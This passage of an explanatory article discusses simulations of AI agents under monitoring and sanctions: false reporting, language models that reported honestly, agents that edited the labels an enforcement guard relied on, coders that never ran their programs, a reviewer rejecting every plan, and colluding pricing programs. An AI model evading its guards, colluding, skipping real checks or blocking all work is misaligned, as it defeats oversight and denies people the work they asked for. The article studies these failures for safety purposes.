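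Han also simulated agents that profit from false reports. Inspecting 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 27% to 54%, but if inspectors couldn't tell whether a report was false, sanctions of any size had no effect. The inequality for the Cournot market predicts this, because p is then zero. When Han gave language models the same opportunity to misreport, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions. Because there were no false reports to deter, the experiment doesn't show whether sanctions would have worked on a language model that did lie.

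### From a simulation to a working system

Simulations are useful for exposing mechanisms. An engineer who has read about the label guard can check whether her own company's agents can edit the labels its guards rely on, without knowing how often DeepSeek did so in a test. She can also check for coders who never run the finished program, or a reviewer who rejects every plan.

The rates carry over much less well. Even within Abdullah X's own scenarios, finding no violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%. At that rate, a company whose agents handle a million restricted files a year could have nearly 10,000 violations. Its files, models and temptations would also differ from those in the test. None of the agents in the settlement had a goal that rewarded getting around the enforcement software, so, as Marsden and colleagues point out, their results don't show how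 well the software would withstand a capable agent trying to do so.

Sanctions are also easier to impose in a simulation. In the Cournot market, the monitoring program could respond to a firm specialising by starting the process that led to a fine. But each firm can make one of the products more cheaply, and a real firm may specialise for that reason alone, without colluding. A regulator would need a way to tell collusion from innocent specialisation, and an innocent firm would need a way to appeal.

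The largest difference is that every firm, miner and coder in these systems is software. The only people involved are the researchers who wrote the rules, so none of the experiments tests how people respond to an institution. In a real market, managers would receive the fine for a pricing program, as they do at Waymo, and they might pay it and let the program keep colluding because collusion earns more than the fine costs.
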